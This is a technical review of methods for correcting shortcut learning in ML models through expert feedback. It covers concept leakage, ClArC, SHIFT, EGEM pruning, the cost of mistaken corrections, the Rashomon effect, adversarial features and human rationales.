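Corrections can fail because a concept score contains information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives the example of a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", when the data contain no fours or fives. The true value of both concepts is always zero, so the true values can't help. But a model could give even digits a score of 0.01 for "4" and odd digits a score of 0.03, and use that difference to classify them. An expert checking the scores would find them accurate. If the expert corrected them all to exactly zero, the model would lose the information it was using.

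In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, concept $i$ leaks information about the answer when

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

that is, when the predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true one does. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage on synthetic data in which the concepts said nothing about the answer. A model that passed on its concept scores as fractions was still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded the scores to zero or one, accuracy fell to near 0.5, as it should have. Rounding may not always be enough, since *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that leakage can occur whatever form the scores take.

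Measuring how accurately a model predicts concepts and answers doesn't reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) includes pairs of models that did about equally well on both but leaked different amounts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the answer. One simple classifier predicts the answer from the true values of those concepts, and another predicts it from the model's scores for them. If the second classifier does much better, the scores contain other information. For example, a model's score for "young" might also encode a basketball team's name, which helps the model recognise men.

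A low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts affect the model's answer, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, and a type called ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information.

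Developers may not want to remove all leakage either. If the expert's list of concepts is incomplete, a model restricted to that list can lose a lot of accuracy, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends some leakage partly for this reason. But if leakage remains, correcting "joint space narrowing" may change more than the model's estimate of the joint space. An expert relying on corrections should test whether the model responds to them as expected, because concept accuracy doesn't measure this.

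### When the expert is unsure

Most tests of interventions assume that the expert's values are certain and correct. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) instead let people enter probabilities, such as 70 per cent for a dagger-shaped beak and 30 per cent for a pointed one. In simulations with chest X-rays and handwritten digits, even a little uncertainty made corrections much less useful to models trained on definite concept values. Training with uncertain values helped, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

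Real uncertainty was harder to handle. The people who labelled the original bird photographs had marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and developers have to turn "probably" into a number before a model can use it. The choice of number sometimes changed the models' accuracy greatly. It also mattered whether the developers assumed that someone unsure about a beak's shape was considering every possible shape or only two similar ones.

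Collins and colleagues then asked 89 people recruited online to describe two birds each and to give probabilities for all 28 groups of concepts. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and most often gave 0 or 100. Their values helped the models much less than the recorded ones had. Some corrected a model's wrong answer, but others made a right answer wrong, even when the procedure picked the concepts whose correction should have helped most. Models trained on uncertain labels handled these values better, but still not well.

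The study probably overstates the difficulty of ordinary cases, because about half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong. The participants also weren't bird experts. But expertise wouldn't have helped with a tail hidden behind a branch, and Collins and colleagues argue that forcing people to give a definite answer may be worse than accepting an uncertain one.

Some concepts take more expertise to correct than others. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) notes that a non-expert can spot a fracture or a medical device on a chest X-ray, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and other signs require a radiologist. Training labels are expensive for the same reason, so some developers use language models to generate them. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating these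 labels as certain. A radiologist who corrects such a model may therefore use a term differently from the way it was applied in the training labels.

### Removing a direction from a network

Most networks have no layer of named concepts, but developers can look for one unwanted concept in a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for an input. Bender and colleagues describe a family of methods for this, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which uses SpRAy to find a confounder and then suppresses it by projection (P-ClArC) or by a penalty during further training (RR-ClArC).

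Both start from images with and without the confounder, such as a copyright tag. Let $a$ be the activations at some layer, written as a list of numbers. The developers estimate a direction $h$, of length one, along which the tag shifts the activations. P-ClArC then replaces the activations of every image with

$$a' = a - h\,h^\top(a - \bar a_0),$$

where $\bar a_0$ is the average for images without a tag. Every image now has the same position along $h$, that of a typical untagged picture, so later layers can't read the tag from that direction. This needs no retraining. RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and adds a term to the loss:

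$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\big(h^\top \nabla_a f(a)\big)^2.$$

The new term is large if moving the activations along $h$ would change the output $f$. It resembles the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues but uses a direction instead of a mask, so it can also target a confounder that has no fixed location in the image. Like that penalty, it constrains the network only near the training examples.

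Either method can do damage if $h$ is wrong. A common way to estimate it is to train a linear classifier to tell tagged images from untagged ones and use its weights. But the weights that detect a tag best needn't point in the direction in which the tag moves the activations. Suppose one unit responds to both the tag $t$ and a valid feature $v$, and another responds only to the valid feature:

$$a_1 = t + v, \qquad a_2 = v.$$

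Subtracting the second unit from the first gives $t$, so the classifier's direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Projecting it out, and ignoring constants, leaves both units with the value $v + t/2$. The tag now affects both units, including the second, which was free of it before. The tag moves the activations along $(1,0)$, and projecting out that direction instead would have left $a_2$ unchanged.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) identifies this problem and recommends estimating the direction as $\mathrm{Cov}(a,t)/\mathrm{Var}(t)$, which measures how the activations $a$ vary with the confounder $t$. When the confounder is a tag that an image either has or lacks, this is the average activation of images with the tag minus the average of those without it. In the example it gives $(1,0)$, provided the tag and the valid feature are uncorrelated.

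If they are correlated, that estimate is wrong too. Suppose the tag and the horse each shift the activations by one unit, in perpendicular directions, and that every tagged picture shows a horse but only 20 per cent of the untagged ones do. The difference between the average activations for tagged and untagged pictures is then the full tag shift plus 0.8 of the horse shift. Projecting it out weakens the network's horse signal by 39 per cent and still leaves 39 per cent of the tag signal. It also makes a tag count as evidence against a horse, about 80 per cent as strongly as a real horse still counts in favour. Comparing tagged horses with untagged horses would avoid this, but the expert has to provide enough pictures of both.

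Suppressing even a well-estimated direction can do harm if valid features share it. P-ClArC changes every image, including those without the confounder. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies the suppression only when a condition is met, such as signs that the confounder is affecting the prediction. This spares most of the clean images, but it depends on detecting the confounder reliably each time.

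### Switching off features in a language model

ClArC needs examples of the confounder before it can remove it. In language models, researchers have tried to list a model's features first and let a person pick out the irrelevant ones. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, with only a few in use at a time:

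$$a = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. A person can guess what a feature represents by reading passages where it is strong.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this in a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found the features that most affected its answers, had a person judge which were irrelevant to the profession, and set the strength of those features to zero. The classifier then relied much less on gender. After they retrained it with those features switched off, it was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. The method needed no biographies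 of female professors or male nurses, which would have revealed that the classifier was relying on gender.

This was an easy case for human judgement, because people readily agree that a pronoun doesn't determine whether someone is a nurse. Switching off features also leaves $\varepsilon$ in place, so any information about gender that the autoencoder failed to capture can still reach the classifier.

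Later work gives more general reasons for caution. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders from different random starting points. In one large autoencoder, only about 30 per cent of the features reappeared when they changed the starting point. The list of features that a person judges therefore depends partly on chance, and another training run might split gender across other features or encode it in one that looks relevant. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoders could help to identify spurious correlations, but that simpler methods working directly on the activations did about as well. Developers who use SHIFT should therefore compare it with such a method, and test the edited classifier on at least a few cases where the shortcut gives the wrong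 answer.

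## Faults that remain when the expert approves

Penalties, counterexamples and edits all start from an expert's objection. If the expert has none, the model goes into use unchanged, like the horse classifier that a user approved after checking it only on pictures without copyright tags. Linhardt and colleagues designed a correction method for this situation, where ClArC can't help because the user has no examples of the confounder.

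### What an approval covers

The user's approval doesn't show how the model handles pictures with features that the inspected ones lacked. If none of the inspected pictures has a tag, attribution maps can't highlight one and SpRAy can't find a cluster of tagged pictures.

A user who checks several hundred images is unlikely to miss a confounder just through bad luck in sampling. In one collection of skin-lesion photographs that Linhardt and colleagues used, 1.5 per cent of the training images of ordinary moles showed a coloured patch. A random sample of 700 of those images would include about ten with patches, and the chance of it including none is about 1 in 40,000. A user with that many images would miss the patches only if the images came from a different source, such as a clinic that doesn't use patches. Someone who buys a model and tests it on their own images is using a different source.

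*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* describes a detector of manufacturing defects that looked sound. The attribution maps put most of the weight on the actual defects, and the detector missed only 4 per cent of them. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, it missed 26 per cent, because it had also been relying on very fine detail across the image, which the better method smoothed away.

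People who see explanations become a little more cautious. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who were not warned about artefacts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on an artefact was 4 without explanations and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of three kinds of explanation. Even among participants who were warned, only the group with concept-based explanations rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

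### Pruning what the approved examples don't use

Linhardt and colleagues propose a remedy, explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), which searches for new weights that preserve the approved explanations while making the model respond as little as possible to anything else.

Take one layer of a network. Neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ in the next layer through the weight $w_{ij}$. In their simplest versions, several common explanation methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, give this connection the score $R_{ij} = a_i w_{ij} d_j$, where $d_j$ reflects how much neuron $j$ matters to the output. For each connection, EGEM chooses the weight that minimises

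$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\big(a_i w_{ij} d_j - a_i w_{ij}^{\text{old}} d_j\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big(w_{ij} d_j\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over the approved examples and $d_j$ counts as fixed. The left-hand term measures how far the explanation has moved. The right-hand term measures how strongly the model would respond if neuron $i$ became active. It doesn't contain $a_i$, so it also penalises connections from neurons that the approved examples never activate. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_{ij}$ to zero gives

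$$w_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{E}[a_i^2 d_j^2]}{\mathrm{E}[a_i^2 d_j^2] + \lambda\,\mathrm{E}[d_j^2]}\; w_{ij}^{\text{old}}.$$

If $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, $d_j$ cancels. Every weight leaving neuron $i$ then shrinks by the same factor, so developers can leave the weights alone and multiply the neuron's activation by

$$c_i = \frac{\mathrm{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathrm{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a neuron with a mean squared activation of 9 keeps 90 per cent of its signal, and one with a mean squared activation of 0.01 keeps about 1 per cent. If the first neuron responds to horses and the second to copyright tags, the rule removes nearly all of the shortcut, even if nobody knew about it.

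This rule no longer uses the explanations, only activations, so the expert's approval affects only which examples it averages over. In most of their experiments, Linhardt and colleagues counted every correctly classified image without the artefact as approved. The expert therefore contributes less than the method's name suggests.

Retraining the model on the same clean images leaves a neuron's outgoing weights unchanged if the neuron is inactive on all of them. In ordinary training, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation of the neuron it leaves, so these weights get a gradient of zero. EGEM instead disconnects the neuron, because its inactivity makes $c_i$ zero.

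### When features share neurons

A network seldom reserves a neuron for copyright tags. Suppose that a horse signal $v$, with mean 0 and variance 9 across the approved pictures, and a tag signal $t$ both affect two neurons:

$$a_1 = v + t, \qquad a_2 = v - t.$$

The approved pictures have no tags, so both neurons have a mean squared activation of 9. EGEM with $\lambda = 1$ keeps 90 per cent of each neuron's activation, and therefore 90 per cent of the tag signal.

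The variant PCA-EGEM first converts the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the approved examples vary along them. It scales the components by the same rule and then converts them back into activations. Here the components are $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2\,v$, with variance 18, and $(a_1 - a_2)/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2\,t$, which is zero on every approved picture. The rule therefore keeps 95 per cent of the horse signal and removes the tag signal.

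This works perfectly only because the two signals are perpendicular. If the tag affected only the first neuron, its shift would have a component of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in the horse direction, and the rule would keep nearly all of that component. Linhardt and colleagues list such overlap as an open problem and suggest applying their rule to directions that better separate a model's strategies. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a method for finding such directions. In one test, a single strategy isolated by this method distinguished images that had a Clever Hans feature from images that didn't, with an AUC of 0.909.

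PCA-EGEM also works on a wider range of confounders. Linhardt and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits in which the confounder was a blur, a missing lower part or a shift in colour. PCA-EGEM remained accurate on all three, while plain EGEM lost accuracy, probably because such changes affect many neurons at once.

### Tests with a hidden artefact

For the main tests, Linhardt and colleagues used models trained on images with an artefact in one class. They refined each model on 700 correctly classified clean images per class, repeating images when fewer were available. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with the artefact added to each.

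| Task | Artefact | Share of affected class in training | Result with PCA-EGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Three pixels in a corner | 70% | Artefact has almost no effect |
| Skin lesions | Coloured patch | 1.5% | Gain of more than 10 points on contaminated images |
| Carton or a similar object (three tasks) | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | Most robust method on two of the three tasks |
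| Mountain bike or tandem | Grey frame | 2.8% | No gain on contaminated images |

The original digit model lost about 30 per cent of its clean accuracy when every image carried the artefact. Every method the researchers tried, including retraining, recovered most of that loss. But retraining needed more than 200 images per class to reach 90 per cent on the contaminated digits, while the other methods did so with 25.

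The skin lesion task was harder. PCA-EGEM was the only method to gain more than 10 points on contaminated images, and it kept its accuracy on clean ones, but it didn't completely remove the patch's influence. Retraining improved accuracy on clean images but left it virtually unchanged on contaminated ones, so a user who could see only the clean score would have preferred the retrained model.

Retraining did best on both kinds of image at telling cartons from envelopes, so it can be the better choice. But it can pick up new shortcuts from a small clean collection, which EGEM can't do because it only weakens responses the model already has. On the mountain-bike task, no method improved accuracy on contaminated images. The frame had done little harm to begin with, and the researchers think pruning did more harm than good.

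They also tried PCA-EGEM on a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They had added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews in training. With the sentence added to every test review, the original model scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing. After pruning based on 2,000 clean reviews, it scored 88.8 per cent, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.4 to 90.1 per cent. The added sentence produced no shortcut without the word "unrefined". The model splits that word into pieces, and the piece "fine" seems to have caused the problem, which a film critic would have had little chance of anticipating.

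### Valid strategies that are rare

EGEM can't distinguish a shortcut from a valid strategy that the model doesn't need for the approved examples. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 when a genuine sign of disease is present and 0 otherwise. If the sign appears in every approved image, the neuron's mean squared activation is 9 and it keeps 90 per cent of its signal. If the sign appears in only 1 per cent of them, the mean is 0.09 and the neuron keeps only 8 per cent, which makes the model worse for patients who have the sign.

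Linhardt and colleagues found both a benefit and a cost when they pruned a model that detected blond hair in portraits of celebrities. They approved 200 images of each class in which at least 75 per cent of the explanation fell on the area where hair would be. The original model had treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair. After pruning, collars influenced the model much less, and it identified more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties. The original model also identified more of them when the researchers covered the bottom of each picture with an image of a wall, which supports the idea that collars had caused it to miss them.

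But the pruned model found fewer of the blond people who wore hats or whose pictures were blurry. Their hair was hard to see, and the original model had probably compensated with weakly related clues such as lipstick. Those clues are shortcuts too, but they helped with these pictures. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the work, the researchers plan to make the pruning more precise so that it does less damage to useful neurons.

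With only 25 or 50 approved images per class, pruning often still protected the model against the artefact, but accuracy on clean images tended to fall because the sample didn't cover all the features the model needed. Larger samples usually reduce this loss of accuracy.

### Choosing the strength without seeing the fault

A larger $\lambda$ removes more of both the hidden shortcut and the valid strategies. The user can measure the damage to valid strategies on clean data, at least for common cases, but can't measure the benefit without contaminated images. Linhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the strongest pruning that keeps the loss of accuracy on held-out clean images within a limit they call slack. They used 5 per cent in their experiments and suggest 1 to 5 per cent as a rule of thumb.

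The best limit varied. On the digits, a slack of 5 per cent reduced accuracy by about 4 per cent, while zero slack would have removed the shortcut without reducing accuracy. The best limit also varied among the three carton tasks, even though they had the same artefact. The researchers chose their rule of thumb using results on contaminated images, which a real user wouldn't have. It is a reasonable starting point, but a user can't check whether it suits a particular model until the shortcut becomes apparent.

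Defences against backdoors, shortcuts that an attacker has planted in a model, face the same difficulty. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) includes a comparison with Fine-Pruning, a 2018 defence that removes the neurons least active on clean data and then retrains the rest. The researchers set its strength much as Linhardt and colleagues do, pruning as much as they could while keeping performance on clean data within 2.5 per cent of the baseline.

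Linhardt and colleagues suggest running the original and pruned models side by side after deployment and monitoring for inputs on which their outputs differ. These inputs are worth showing to an expert because they are likely to contain something that was rare or missing in the approved examples. The expert can then judge whether the pruning removed a shortcut or a valid strategy.

Once someone has found the fault, developers can remove the parts of the model that cause it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* reports that CLIP, a widely used pretrained image model, relied on text in pictures. When classifying trucks by type, removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text raised accuracy on images with an added logo from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent, without lowering accuracy on the original images.

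Knowing about a fault isn't always enough to correct it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) identified 40 neurons, out of 512 in a skin-lesion model's second-to-last layer, that responded to red skin, plasters or rulers. After researchers removed all 40, the model was still highly sensitive to these artefacts. This may be partly due to the choice of layer. Linhardt and colleagues found that skin-lesion images with and without a coloured patch were easiest to tell apart in the layers closest to the input, so by the second-to-last layer the patch's influence may already have mixed with the lesion's.

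## What a mistaken correction does

Experts sometimes object to features that a model is right to use. Bove and colleagues cite cases from insurance fraud and environmental studies in which users doubted accurate predictions because the explanations clashed with their knowledge. One remedy the researchers mention is to change the model until its explanations fit what users already know, which does harm if the users are wrong.

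The two-feature problem gives an idea of how much a mistaken correction can reduce accuracy. A model predicts a label from a noisy measurement $x_1$ and a cleaner one $x_2$, and an expert excludes $x_2$, believing it to be a confounder. If the expert is wrong and the link between $x_2$ and the label holds everywhere, removing $x_2$ lowers accuracy from 98.7 to 84.1 per cent and brings no benefit. The model makes about twelve times as many errors.

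### The break-even point

Developers seldom know whether a link will hold, so let $q$ be the chance that it breaks at deployment. If they keep the feature, the expected accuracy is $98.7(1-q) + 53.9q$ per cent. If they remove it, accuracy is 84.1 per cent either way. Removal is better when

$$q > \frac{98.7 - 84.1}{98.7 - 53.9} \approx 0.33.$$

A confounder's link to the label may last, so the expert's confidence that the feature is a confounder differs from $q$. Let $p$ be the chance that the feature is a confounder and $r$ the chance that a confounder's link breaks where the model will be used. If a valid feature's link never breaks, $q = pr$. If the expert is 60 per cent sure that the feature is a confounder and $r$ is 0.5, then $q$ is 0.3 and developers should keep the feature. The expert can estimate $p$, but the developers may know more about $r$, which depends on how they collected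 the data and where they will use the model.

The threshold of 0.33 applies if a broken link makes the confounder random. If the link reversed instead, so that the confounder pointed to the wrong answer, the uncorrected model's accuracy would drop to 9.0 per cent and the threshold to 0.16.

The threshold also moves when some errors do more harm than others. Let $a$ be the average extra harm per case from removing the feature when the link holds, and $b$ the average extra harm from keeping it when the link breaks. Removal is then better when $q > a/(a+b)$. If every error is equally harmful, $a$ is 14.6 and $b$ is 30.2, so the threshold is again 0.33. If the errors caused by keeping the feature are five times as harmful as the others, the threshold falls to 0.09. If the errors caused by removing it are five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 0.71. In the pneumonia example, a patient could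 be sent home and die if the asthma pattern is kept, while removing it wrongly would lead to an unnecessary hospital stay, so a doctor could reasonably remove it on a slight suspicion that the link breaks.

In the two-feature problem, the threshold doesn't change just because a missed case is worse than a false alarm. Each rule makes both kinds of error equally often, so the difference in severity multiplies $a$ and $b$ by the same factor.

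The sugar beet study provides real data for a rough version of this calculation. Ruling out the agar lowered the hyperspectral network's accuracy by 4 points on the original images but raised it by 6 or 32 points on the altered ones, depending on how the researchers filled the background. This gives thresholds of 0.4 and 0.11, though neither fill looks much like a field. Schramowski and colleagues assumed that the feedback was right and left the effects of wrong feedback to later research. They acknowledge that even an expert can't be certain what a valid explanation would be for a leaf in an early stage of disease.

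### When a correction costs nothing

Removing $x_2$ lowers accuracy so much because $x_1$ alone is too noisy to replace it. If the noise in $x_1$ instead had a variance of 0.1, a rule that used only $x_1$ would be right 99.92 per cent of the time, and the rule $s = x_1 + x_2$ would be right 99.96 per cent of the time. That difference would be hard to detect on held-out data. But if the link between $x_2$ and the label broke, the first rule would be as accurate as before, while the second rule's accuracy would fall to 75.0 per cent. An expert who correctly ruled out $x_2$ would prevent that loss, and would lower accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points while the link held.

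D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish these two situations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In a *structural* failure, a model can't get the best score on the collected data without using the misleading feature. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that wasn't in the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that, in this case, making a model use the right strategy need not lower its held-out score.

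The statistician Leo Breiman had named this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss is below a chosen threshold, for example

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L_{\min} + \varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss in that class and $\varepsilon$ is the loss that developers will tolerate.

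In epidemic forecasting, expert knowledge can help choose between models that fit the data equally well. A standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that people stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the case counts determine only that difference. The values $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$. But the first epidemic peaks with 1.5 per cent of the population infected and the second with 30 per cent. Someone who knows from studies of patients that people stay infectious for about ten days can choose the second forecast.

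Neural networks can differ in similar ways because of chance alone. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also trained language models to rate how similar two sentences were. The models did about equally well at this task, but differed in how closely their associations between gender and occupation followed American employment statistics, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

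Before removing a feature, developers can check whether an equally good model without it exists. *Position* (2024) describes model class reliance, the range of a feature's importance across the Rashomon set. If the range begins near zero, some good model barely uses the feature. This check works best for simple models. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for some decision trees and additive models but can only sample from it for neural networks, so failing to find a neural network that does without the feature doesn't prove that the feature is necessary.

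A correction that doesn't worsen performance on held-out data can still be wrong, and testing on the same data won't reveal the mistake. If the infection actually lasted one day, the expert's choice of ten days would fit the early case counts just as well but predict a peak twenty times too high.

### Features that people can't see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a model's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that such alterations can work by changing features that people can't perceive but that carry real information about the label.

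To test this, they used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten categories. They altered each training picture imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to a category they had chosen, then relabelled the picture with that category. The new labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

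When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, the network scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. When they gave every picture from one category the same new label, it scored 43.7 per cent. The second result is stronger evidence because the visible features consistently went with the wrong label, so learning from them would have lowered the score. In the random version, the alterations could have added faint traces of visible features, and they cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind.

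An expert would have no reason to approve of such a feature, but removing it can make a model less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues show this mathematically for two classes of normally distributed data. They also describe a dataset on which a model can ignore these features and be perfectly accurate. Here too, how much accuracy is lost depends on what else the data contain.

The experiments don't show that the invisible features are valid, because the test photographs came from the same benchmark as the training photographs. A copyright tag could also predict the labels under those conditions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes the features as information reliably present in real-world data, but tests within a benchmark can't establish that. The features would also have to predict labels in photographs from other sources.

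### Rationales that help and rationales that mislead

In research on text, people often mark a *rationale*, the words that justify an answer. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied when rationales make a model more accurate. They used three tasks in which a model judges a statement against a text: reading comprehension (MultiRC), fact-checking against Wikipedia (FEVER) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI).

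In the standard method, one network learns to pick the words that people marked, and a second network answers using only the words the first one picked. Carton and colleagues tried several changes, such as penalising missed words more than extra ones. The best model for each task left the unpicked words visible to the second network but tagged them as less important.

| Task | Accuracy without rationales | Standard method | Best variant |
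|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The standard method lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. The best variant improved on the model without rationales, but the gain on E-SNLI was not statistically significant. That variant was also chosen from as many as 72 versions, which may make its results look better than they are.

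Carton and colleagues then introduced errors into the MultiRC rationales to see which kinds mattered. An ordinary model scored 74 per cent when given only the human rationale and 68 per cent when given the whole text. Deleting about 40 per cent of the marked words removed this advantage, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On the other two tasks, deleting about a tenth of the marked words removed any advantage. Deleting a marked word resembles ruling out a valid feature, while adding an irrelevant one resembles failing to rule out a confounder. An expert who is unsure whether to rule out a feature should therefore keep it.

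Even an undamaged rationale could mislead the model. The model answered 26 per cent of the MultiRC examples wrongly from the rationale alone. It would have answered about 27 per cent of those correctly from the full text, so the rationale turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7 per cent of all examples. The reason may be that people leave useful text unmarked. For example, one FEVER claim was that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human rationale omitted the statement that Legendary belongs to the Wanda Group, which would have made it easier to see that the claim was false.

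Incomplete feedback seems less dangerous than wrong feedback. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) guided image models with boxes drawn around objects. Boxes on 10 per cent of the images moved the attributions onto the objects about as well as boxes on all of them, and with one of the two losses tested, the coarseness of the boxes made little difference. But these results measure where the attributions fall, not whether the models' answers are right.

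*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) found that penalties on attributions raised the share of importance on the relevant region by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Using rationales to change the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points when the shortcut was separable from the relevant part of the image. A mistaken correction could look successful if developers judged it by whether the model's explanations now matched the expert's.

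Few studies deliberately give a model wrong feedback, though the tests of counterfactual knowledge distillation included a random teacher, and Friedrich and colleagues tried arbitrary masks. But experts' errors are seldom random. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) considers a teacher who corrects a learner by naming a feature that separates two examples, such as stripes for a zebra and a horse, and who sometimes makes mistakes. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) cites a limit on the learner's errors that depends on how many rounds the teacher gets wrong. Occasional slips would therefore do limited damage, but an expert who misunderstands a feature may repeat the error whenever that feature appears.

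### Feedback that repeats the training data

An expert who has seen a model's explanation may just repeat what it shows. If developers treat the expert's answer as independent knowledge, they count the same data twice, including any accidental patterns in it.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, measured this with 48 students and researchers, three of whom they excluded. The model predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products, with 824 keywords as features but only 500 training reviews. Participants used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 keywords was relevant. For 23 participants, every slider started at zero, while for the other 22, each started at the model's estimate.

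Participants who saw the model's estimates gave answers closer to them, with an average correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.33 for those who didn't see them. For example, the model gave "heavy" a 20 per cent chance of being relevant. Participants who saw this figure put the chance at 36 per cent on average, and those who didn't put it at 52 per cent.

Daee and colleagues corrected for the influence by assuming that participants combined the displayed estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem. If the model shows the probability $m$ and the participant answers $u$, the participant's own contribution is the ratio of the odds,

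$$\frac{u/(1-u)}{m/(1-m)}.$$

For "best", the model showed a probability of 0.89 and the participants' average answer was 0.90. The odds ratio is only 1.1, so the participants had added almost nothing, yet treating their 0.90 as independent evidence would raise the probability to almost 99 per cent. For "recommend", the model showed 0.16 and the average answer was 0.74, an odds ratio of 15, so the participants had added a great deal.

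The model's mean squared error on new reviews was 1.835 without feedback. Uncorrected feedback lowered it to 1.749 in the group that saw no estimates and 1.744 in the group that did. In the group that saw estimates, correcting for the double counting lowered the error further, to 1.705, and improved predictions for all 22 participants. The double counting had therefore reduced the benefit of the feedback without making it harmful. People don't follow Bayes' theorem exactly, and Daee and colleagues warn that they may anchor on a displayed number, adjusting it too little. Asking experts for their view before showing them the explanation would avoid some of this, but it wouldn't work when they need the explanation to notice the feature at all.

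### Safeguards

The simplest protection against a mistaken objection is to reduce the model's reliance on the feature without forbidding it. Suppose the chance of a broken link in the original two-feature problem is one in three. Expected accuracy is then 83.8 per cent if the confounder keeps its weight of 4, 84.1 per cent if it is removed, and 88.7 per cent if its weight is reduced to 0.5. Removing the confounder gives higher expected accuracy than a weight of 0.5 only if the chance of a broken link exceeds 0.71.

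In this problem, a weight of zero is best only if the link is certain to break, because a very small weight $w$ raises accuracy in proportion to $w$ where the link holds but lowers it only in proportion to $w^2$ where the link is broken. Developers can't set a feature's influence so precisely in a neural network, though, and a moderate gradient penalty may leave more of the shortcut than they intended.

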